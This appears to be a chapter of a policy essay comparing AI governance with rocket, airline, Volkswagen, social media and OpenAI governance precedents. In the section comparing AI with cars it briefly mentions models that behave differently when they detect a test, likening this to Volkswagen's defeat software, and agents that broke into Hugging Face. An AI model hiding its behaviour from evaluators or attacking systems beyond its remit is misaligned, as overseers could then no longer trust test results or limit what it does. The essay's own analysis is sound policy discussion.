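### Rockets

A rocket company needs an FAA licence to launch. It must show that it can launch without endangering uninvolved people or property, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FAA adds up the risk to everyone who might be in the path of debris. The total must be low enough that 10,000 similar launches would be expected to kill or seriously injure no more than one member of the public.

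People on board rockets get much less protection. Federal law bars the FAA from regulating their safety until January 1, 2028, with a few exceptions, according to FAA's *Human Space Flight*. The company must warn passengers in writing about the risks, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for them. Passengers and operators must also waive claims against each other, according to slides by the FAA (2024).

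Congress imposed this ban in 2004 to let a young industry develop with fewer burdens. *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, from the Congressional Research Service, recounts that the ban was meant to last eight years but that Congress has extended it several times. In September 2023 the FAA told Congress it believed that both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that some people question whether the FAA knows enough to write good rules. The Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group, argues in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* for keeping the ban at least eight more years.

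No passenger had died on a commercial human spaceflight by May 2025, though a crew member died in a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, 2025). There have been too few flights for this to be strong evidence that the ban on regulation is safe. The ban more clearly shows how hard it can be to end a "temporary" pause on regulation.

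Still, the distinction behind the ban is sensible. A passenger can decide whether a trip to space is worth the danger, while someone living under the flight path has no such choice. The same distinction could apply to AI. A company that uses a model to sort its own invoices can accept the risk of mistakes, but the public can't consent to the risk that someone uses the model to build a weapon.

Launch companies must also be able to pay for damage to bystanders. In 1988 Congress set up a scheme with three layers:

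| Layer | Who pays | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory insurance | The launch company's insurer | The largest loss the FAA considers realistically possible, up to $500 million |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers, if Congress approves the money | About another $4 billion in today's money |
| Anything beyond that | The launch company | No limit |

The FAA bases the amount of insurance a launch company must carry for bystanders on an amount that damage has less than about a one in 10 million chance of exceeding. Suppose it requires $100 million for a launch. If the rocket then caused $1 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $100 million and the government $900 million. If it caused $10 billion of damage, the company would owe about $6 billion itself.

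Congress created the indemnity to help American launch companies compete with government-backed foreign ones. It made the indemnity temporary, then repeatedly extended it. The scheme ensures compensation for victims of most accidents, but it weakens the company's incentive to prevent the largest ones, since taxpayers bear much of the cost of those. The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear plants at least makes other reactor owners pay the next part of the cost after the responsible company's share.

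Copying this scheme for AI would be difficult because the FAA's calculation depends on a rocket's route, its fuel load and the number of people living below, and nobody has comparable figures for an AI model. The two lower layers would also cover only about 0.2% of the cost of the $2 trillion accident in the earlier example.

### Special rules about owners

Some ownership arrangements in these industries are unusual. The governments of France, Germany and Spain own about a quarter of Airbus, and a charitable foundation owns most of Bosch, the car-parts maker. Legislatures have also written special ownership rules for satellites, airlines and Volkswagen, though not mainly to prevent accidents.

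In 1962 the United States needed someone to run its communications satellites. The government had paid for much of the rocket and satellite technology, and AT&T, which dominated the telephone business, was the obvious choice. Several senators wanted public ownership instead and filibustered until the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927. Congress then created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private company with unusual owners.

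According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, communications companies such as AT&T, ITT and Western Union held half of the corporation's shares, and the public could buy the rest. No communications company could vote for more than three candidates for the board, which kept AT&T from controlling it. Under the U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962), the president appointed three of the fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. The act also required the president to help plan the satellite system and continuously review its development.

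In his *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (1962), President John F. Kennedy told the people setting up the company, known as Comsat, that they were not government officials but would need to stay in close contact with government agencies. The three directors appointed by the president could object and learn what the company was planning, but the other twelve could outvote them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea that the government appoint one or a few directors of an AI company would have the same limits. Comsat's special status did not last. AT&T sold its stake in 1973, and in 2000 Congress lifted the remaining ownership limits and Lockheed Martin bought the company.

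The United States and the European Union restrict foreign ownership of airlines. Foreigners may hold no more than 25% of the votes in an American airline, and its president and at least two thirds of its directors must be US citizens. The European Union requires member states or their citizens to own more than half of an airline and to control it. One purpose is military, since the American government can call on airlines to carry troops and supplies in an emergency. Another is diplomatic, because countries negotiate landing rights for their own airlines and don't want a third country's investors to benefit.

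American officials strictly enforce the limits on foreign ownership of airlines. Before Virgin America could start flying in 2007, they made it reduce the influence of its British investor, Richard Branson's Virgin Group, and replace its chief executive. None of this made the planes safer, and the limits make it harder for airlines to raise money. If governments come to see AI mainly as a military asset, they may well adopt similar limits for AI companies. That would keep foreign investors from controlling a model's release, but domestic owners might still release it too early.

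The Volkswagen law is a closer parallel to the trusts and golden shares that people propose for AI. The Nazi regime founded Volkswagen partly with money it had seized from trade unions, and after the war the unions, the workers, the West German government and the state of Lower Saxony all claimed the company. According to Germany's account in the European Court of Justice's *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007), the workers and unions gave up their claims in 1959 in return for protection from any single dominant shareholder.

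The 1960 law that privatised Volkswagen capped each shareholder's votes at 20%, however many shares it owned. It required more than 80% of the votes for major decisions, instead of the usual 75%. It also let the federal government and Lower Saxony each name two members of the supervisory board, which oversees management, as long as they owned any shares.

In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that these provisions illegally deterred investors from other EU countries. According to the court's summary, *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), Germany argued that they protected workers but could not explain why this required public authorities to have a permanently strengthened position. The government's 2008 bill in the Bundestag repealed the cap and the guaranteed seats but kept the 80% rule. DW's *Court backs special law* reported that the court accepted the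 revised law in 2013.

Lower Saxony can still veto Volkswagen decisions covered by the 80% rule, because the law requires more than 80% of the votes and the other shareholders together have exactly 80%. Lower Saxony has 20%, the Porsche and Piëch families' holding company 53.3%, Qatar 17% and everyone else 9.7%, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?*.

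Lower Saxony's power at Volkswagen delayed job cuts in 2026 but did not stop them. Managers proposed to cut up to 100,000 jobs, and in July the supervisory board, where worker representatives and Lower Saxony together hold a majority, rejected the plan by 12 votes to 7. The managers then threatened to ask the shareholders instead, using a provision of German company law that might have let them avoid the 80% rule. In September the board unanimously approved the job cuts. In exchange, Amann and Steitz report in *Fear and compromise*, the managers postponed a plan to turn the car and components divisions into separate companies, which would have reduced Lower Saxony's power.

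Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen did not stop the company from cheating on emissions tests. The state had two members on the supervisory board while Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official test. The software reduced pollution during the test and let it rise again on the road. Researchers in West Virginia noticed the difference by measuring exhaust while driving, and American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. The directors could have asked for tests like these, but outsiders with their own equipment carried them out.

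### How AI compares

| | Cars, aircraft and rockets | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst accident | Hundreds of deaths in one crash | No agreed upper limit |
| Failures | Usually visible, and engineers can often reproduce them | Sometimes hidden, and hard to reproduce reliably |
| Safety standard | Measurable limits and tests | Many tests, but no agreed level that counts as safe |
| Speed of change | Years between major designs | Months between major models |
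| Copying | Requires a factory | Requires only the model's files and enough computers |
| Acting on its own | Mostly narrow, automatic functions | Agents that choose their own steps towards a goal |

The size of the worst possible accident matters most, because regulators wrote many of the rules for cars and planes after fatal accidents. The deadliest accident in aviation killed 583 people in 1977, when two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife. Airlines and regulators then changed how crews work together and the words that pilots and controllers use for takeoff. An AI catastrophe that killed millions might also lead to better rules, but that would be an unacceptable way to get them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a catastrophe is unlikely, the comparison with cars and planes is much closer. Most everyday AI failures, such as a bad medical summary or a faulty payment, are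 small enough for regulators to learn from.

In some ways AI failures are easier to investigate than crashes. A developer can record everything an agent does and run the same model thousands of times, while crash investigators have to work from wreckage and flight recorders. But a model may respond differently each time, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. At Volkswagen, people wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, so there may be no engineer at fault and no memo showing intent. Regulators would need to check how models behave in actual use, as they can with cars by measuring exhaust on the road.

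AI also lacks anything like the crash dummy or the one-in-a-billion rule. Developers test whether a model will help with a weapon or deceive its users, but nobody can convert the scores into a probability of disaster. This is a serious problem for the car model of regulation, since a company that certified its own AI as safe would be relying mostly on its own judgment. It is also a problem for the aircraft model, because an FAA for AI could demand evidence and refuse approval but would have to decide case by case how much evidence was enough. Regulators could begin with narrower standards, such as how well a developer protects its model from theft.

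Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a process ended. The production certificate is a better precedent, because it covers the factory's methods and not only one design. Ball's proposal to examine the whole AI company instead of each model uses similar reasoning. Cars are also becoming more like AI, since makers now change how a car drives by sending it new software overnight.

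Whether copying makes AI harder to regulate than cars depends on who has the files. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it from every customer within hours. Car recalls are much slower, and many owners never bring their cars in. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or a thief has copied. Rules that rely on recalls and lawsuits after the sale therefore suit models that stay on the developer's computers much better than downloadable ones. Any check on a downloadable model has to happen before its release.

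MCAS acted on its own in a limited sense, moving the plane's tail without a command from the pilots. But it could do only one thing, and engineers could work out exactly why it had done it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own targets and methods. Driverless cars fall between the two, and regulators already treat them differently from other cars. California requires a company to get a permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads, but carmakers don't need one to sell ordinary cars.

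In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging. Public rules worked fairly well here against an ordinary company that was hiding facts, but the state knew where the cars were, and the cars could not copy themselves.

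## Social media: founder control, self-regulation and forced sale

Social media developed under much lighter rules than cars, planes or rockets. Nobody needed a licence to launch Facebook in 2004 or Twitter in 2006, and no agency tested their designs. Both companies raised money from ordinary investors. American law also protected them from many lawsuits of the kind carmakers face.

### Section 230

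In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, was responsible for a user's post, much as a newspaper is for its articles, because Prodigy screened what people wrote. This meant a service was safer from lawsuits if it screened nothing. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to end that penalty for moderating.

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, a website may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a Facebook user falsely writes that a restaurant poisons its guests, the restaurant can sue the user but not Facebook. A website is also free to remove, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. The law declares a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

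Courts read the protection broadly and have used it to dismiss claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some claims over sex trafficking. Members of Congress have since proposed dozens of other changes, but none had become law by early 2024.

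A company that learns its product is hurting people and does nothing ordinarily risks a lawsuit, but Section 230 removed much of that risk for social media companies. Social media is therefore an imperfect example of a technology under ordinary rules, and its history is better evidence against giving AI companies immunity than against relying on ordinary law. Section 230 may not protect AI companies much anyway, because it covers only information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers.

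### How much harm social media does

The best evidence on adults comes from experiments. Before the 2018 American elections, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 54th percentile. In 2020, academics and Meta ran a larger experiment with some 35,000 participants. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.04.

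An experiment like this cannot measure the effect of everyone's friends joining at once. Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could measure it because Facebook opened at American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. They compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that already had Facebook and colleges that did not. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But the students were young adults, and Facebook then had no endless feed of videos.

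Most of the evidence on whether social media harms teenagers is correlational. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge objected that this lumps social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. Other psychologists, including Candice Odgers, reply that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

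A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If one Facebook user in ten suffered a loss of 0.6 standard deviations and nobody else was affected, the average loss would be 0.06, the same as in the 2020 experiment. It seems likely to me that a minority of teenagers are badly hurt, but nobody has measured how many.

Researchers still disagree about the harms of social media after two decades and with billions of users to study, so a regulator who waits for agreement on a harm may wait a long time.

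### The lawsuits over minors

Lawyers for young users found a way around Section 230 by suing over the apps' design instead of the posts, blaming features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use. Massachusetts' highest court accepted this distinction in April 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. In August a federal appeals court let the national litigation continue, but only because the companies had appealed too early. According to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), the companies will face trials before they get a ruling on Section 230.

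Few of these cases have reached a verdict, and thousands remain. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted as a child. The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Meta has appealed. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November, when Snap settled with the two plaintiffs (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The other companies had already settled with them, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A jury decides whether a company's negligence hurt one person, so even many verdicts would not settle the argument over social media's average effects.

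New Mexico has gone further than other states. In March, a jury there awarded $375 million after finding that Meta misled users about safety and enabled child sexual exploitation. In August, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a youth mental health fund. In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty, but that case concerned Facebook's privacy promises, not harm to minors. Meta says it will appeal.

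The most important result so far is Meta's August 2026 settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the states. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

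Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main competitors adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). If they do, the daily limit will also fall to one hour. This condition makes sense, because if only one company restricts teenagers, they may just move to a competitor. The money is a weak deterrent. The minimum payment averages $1.2 billion a year, about 1.5% of the $83 billion operating profit that Meta reported for 2025 in its *Proxy Statement* (2026).

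Critics also doubt some of the terms. Teenagers can choose a feed that does not use their personal data, but Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*) that few people change default settings. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that checking ages will require Meta to collect more data on everyone.

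Europe acted somewhat earlier, adopting its Digital Services Act in 2022. According to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, the European Commission made a preliminary finding in April 2026 that Meta was breaking that law by failing to keep children under 13 off its apps. Facebook was 22 years old by then, and people who were 13 when it opened to the public had grown up before any of these rules could protect them.

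### TikTok's forced sale

The lawsuits change how companies treat users but leave the owners in place. With TikTok, Congress targeted the owner, ByteDance, the Chinese company that controlled the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and officials feared that China's government could make ByteDance hand over users' data or secretly change what they saw.

A law passed in April 2024 gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept it available risked fines of $5,000 per user. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline. The court based its decision on the danger to Americans' data, not on the fear of propaganda. President Trump then took office and told officials not to enforce the law. He renewed that order several times, although the law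 allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way.

The TikTok deal closed in January 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal threshold. The law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20%. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which retrains it on American data. Critics doubt that this complies with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm, but the law lets the president decide.

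Governments set ownership rules for a technology when they worry about who controls it, and courts may let them. A government that feared foreign control of an AI company could pass a law like the one on TikTok. But that law was about the owner's nationality and did nothing to make the app safer for teenagers. It also gave one politician great influence over who could buy a major source of news.

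### Zuckerberg's votes

No investor can take control of Meta from Mark Zuckerberg, because his shares carry more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. In May 2026, shareholders rejected a proposal to give every share one vote, by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion (Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026)). Shares with ten votes each carried 3.42 billion votes at the meeting. If all of those votes went against the proposal, about 85% of the votes cast by holders of one-vote shares supported it.

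Meta's board says the structure lets managers focus on the long term. This claim has some merit. In 2025 Meta spent about $21 billion on Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division, which loses money every year. Ordinary shareholders might well have stopped this spending. A founder with the same voting power could also accept the $5 billion delay in the earlier AI example, and investors could not remove him for it.

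Giving ordinary shareholders more power would not necessarily have made Meta safer. At the same meeting, a proposal for a report on linking executives' pay to child safety won only about 11% of the votes cast by ordinary shareholders, on the same assumption about the ten-vote shares. Some investors may have thought the report would be useless, but ordinary shareholders clearly supported equal voting rights much more than they supported this proposal.

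Zuckerberg's own views have changed too. After the 2016 election, Facebook began paying outside fact-checkers. In January 2025 he ended that programme in the United States and loosened the rules on speech about immigration and gender, calling it a return to free expression. People disagree about which policy served the public better. His voting control kept investors from overturning either policy, but it gave supporters of the earlier one no way to stop him from reversing it. The same problem could arise at AI companies whose founders keep special voting power, as Anthropic's have.

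### The Oversight Board

Zuckerberg did give up one power to the Oversight Board, a group of about 20 lawyers, journalists and other outsiders. Since late 2020, the board has decided whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Meta funds it through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back, and the trustees, not Meta's managers, can remove board members. But the money will run out eventually, and Meta decides whether to add more.

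The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but can reject them. The board has had some influence. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

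The board has no authority over most of the features at issue in the lawsuits. It cannot order Meta to turn off autoplay, send fewer notifications or rank posts differently. It also depends on Meta for information, and complained in 2021 that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. When Zuckerberg ended fact-checking, the board could only object afterwards that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as PRI quotes it.

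Anthropic's trust has more formal power than the Oversight Board's trust, because it can choose directors. The Oversight Board can overrule Zuckerberg on a post, but it cannot replace him or anyone who works for him, because its trust has no votes in Meta.

### The sale of Twitter

Twitter had no controlling founder, and each of its shares carried one vote. In April 2022 Elon Musk offered about $44 billion for the company, 38% more than its market price before he disclosed his stake. The directors first adopted a "poison pill", a plan to dilute his stake if it grew too large, but they accepted the offer eleven days after he made it.

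Once Twitter's directors had decided to sell for cash, their *Revlon* duty to get the best price applied, and nobody else offered more. When share prices fell and Musk tried to back out, the directors sued to make him buy the company, and shareholders got the full price. The directors could not reject that price on the grounds that Musk might be a bad owner for the public.

Delaware law lets a board refuse to sell the company, so Gadinis went a little too far in telling Ortutay that refusing such a high offer would have violated the directors' duties. In 2011 the Court of Chancery allowed the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, to keep blocking a cash offer that they sincerely thought was too low. Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, whose shares had traded above $70 in 2021, so its directors could have tried the same argument. They could not safely have refused a price they considered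 excellent because they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have said exactly that. The *Drakes Landing* decision, which exempted them from *Revlon*, supports Gadinis on this point. But no court has ruled on a PBC that turned down a high bid for the public's sake. Twitter's directors would have been asking shareholders to give up about $12 billion, and the shareholders could have elected new directors who would sell. Because the directors served staggered terms, replacing a majority might have taken two annual meetings. PBC status alone would probably only have delayed the sale.

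The directors might also have decided that selling served the public. Musk said he wanted to protect free speech, and Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, called him "the singular solution I trust". Musk later cut about four fifths of the staff and restored many banned accounts, which some users welcomed and others saw as the end of what Twitter stood for. Dorsey could have blocked the sale if he had had voting control like Zuckerberg's, but he would presumably have voted for it.

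## OpenAI: from nonprofit to nonprofit-controlled company

Musk could buy Twitter because its shareholders were willing to sell, but OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015, had no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware that December, created a "non-stock corporation" and stated that OpenAI would fund AI research, would try to open-source its technology "when applicable", and did not exist for anyone's private gain.

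Donors had pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). In a 2016 email, Musk wrote that the nonprofit form might have been the wrong choice, because Google's DeepMind was moving fast and OpenAI lacked urgency.

By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers and staff, but they fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, and later proposed a merger with Tesla. Axios reported that Altman testified that Musk also wanted his control to pass to his children after his death. The other founders refused, arguing that no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Musk left the board in 2018.

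### The profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI set up a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the business while the others supply money and take a share of the profit. The nonprofit controlled the managing partner. Investors had no vote on who ran the business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive.

The cap limited the first investors' total returns to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. One of the first investors who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything their stake earned beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would affect investors only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. If AI came to do most of the world's paid work, the nonprofit would receive much of the gain.

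Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. Its rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

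In November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six board members (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair. They could legally do this without asking investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

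Altman was back within five days. Nearly all the employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, ran the computers OpenAI depended on, and had a licence to its technology. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might well have collapsed without Altman.

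The directors weakened their position by explaining very little. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Employees heard none of this at the time, so they had little reason to risk their jobs and savings for the board.

The board could lawfully have refused to take Altman back. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same technology at an ordinary company, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about the mission might have given in for that reason.

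Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats in the settlement, though no investor had the right to vote them out. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought it, became chair. In March 2024 a law firm that had reviewed the events concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

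The campaign group Public Citizen told the attorneys general that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023 (*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*). This claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The board could not dismiss a popular chief executive against the wishes of the staff, but nobody had tested whether it could delay a model's release.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

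Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) should "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no special powers, and would run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion.

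Musk made that figure harder to defend in February by offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it block an unwanted bid. So the rights that now protect OpenAI's mission may also have appealed to its managers as protection from Musk.

Critics argued that no price for the nonprofit's control would be high enough. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the critics' view, control over the company building AGI served that purpose directly, and a large fund for hospitals and schools would not replace it. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the legal arguments in a petition against its plans "collapse under a fair account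 of the facts". By then, it had dropped the most disputed part of those plans, announcing on May 5, 2025, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI's own account of this is incomplete. OpenAI says on its website that the nonprofit has "always" controlled the for-profit business, and that the new structure followed "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the announcement of the new structure, says only that OpenAI "made several changes" as a result of that dialogue. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) says that OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

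The attorneys general had a strong position because they could sue and OpenAI was short of time. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but could cut its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past that deadline and cost OpenAI billions, even if OpenAI eventually won.

### Shares and votes since October 2025

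OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on October 28, 2025, exchanging the old claims on its profits for ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | Ordinary shareholders | A board that the Foundation appoints |
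| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing, since they balance several interests | The mission in safety and security decisions, otherwise a balance |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No mention of caps | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

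At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's technology, now including AGI, until 2032. Its rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier (Fortune (2025)).

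The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps in exchange for a larger share of the profits below them. OpenAI has not published all the caps, so this example assumes they totaled $1 trillion. If the business paid its owners $500 billion, the Foundation would have received about $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion from its 26% stake under the new ones. If the business paid them $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

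The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the company would then be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost claim the warrant replaces. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

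The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, and not through its 26% stake. Under OpenAI's agreement with Bonta (California Department of Justice, 2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide to give up the Class N shares.

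OpenAI says that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but does not mention that shareholders can also remove them. Removal takes two thirds of the shareholders' votes under the company's certificate, according to Not For Private Gain. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need about nine tenths of the remaining shares, based on October 2025 holdings, which they could not reach without Microsoft. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director they considered too cautious but could not choose the successor.

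### What the attorneys general can enforce

The two attorneys general made the mission-first rule for safety decisions a condition of not objecting. They also required OpenAI to make senior managers available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change, at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement does not give the attorney general a veto, so the attorney general would have to negotiate or sue to stop a change.

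The attorneys general also made the company adopt OpenAI's 2018 Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. One of Delaware's lawyers called the Charter a key concession. But the promise is not in the company's certificate, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to be legally binding.

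### The safety committee and the two boards

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In the earlier example, it could order the $5 billion delay. That would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion through its 26% stake, but the committee's members are not allowed to take that loss into account.

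A resolution from September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in more detail, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge how it uses this power, which is its strongest. Not For Private Gain also doubts that part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have their own full-time staff.

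The Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreements, counts 11 directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Two of the nine, the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. When the Foundation decides whether to replace the company's directors, the nine are voting on their own seats and can outvote the other two. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

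Directors who serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the company must put the mission first in every decision at the Foundation, but only in safety and security decisions at the company. California requires them to take yearly training on the difference, which the company's chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers.

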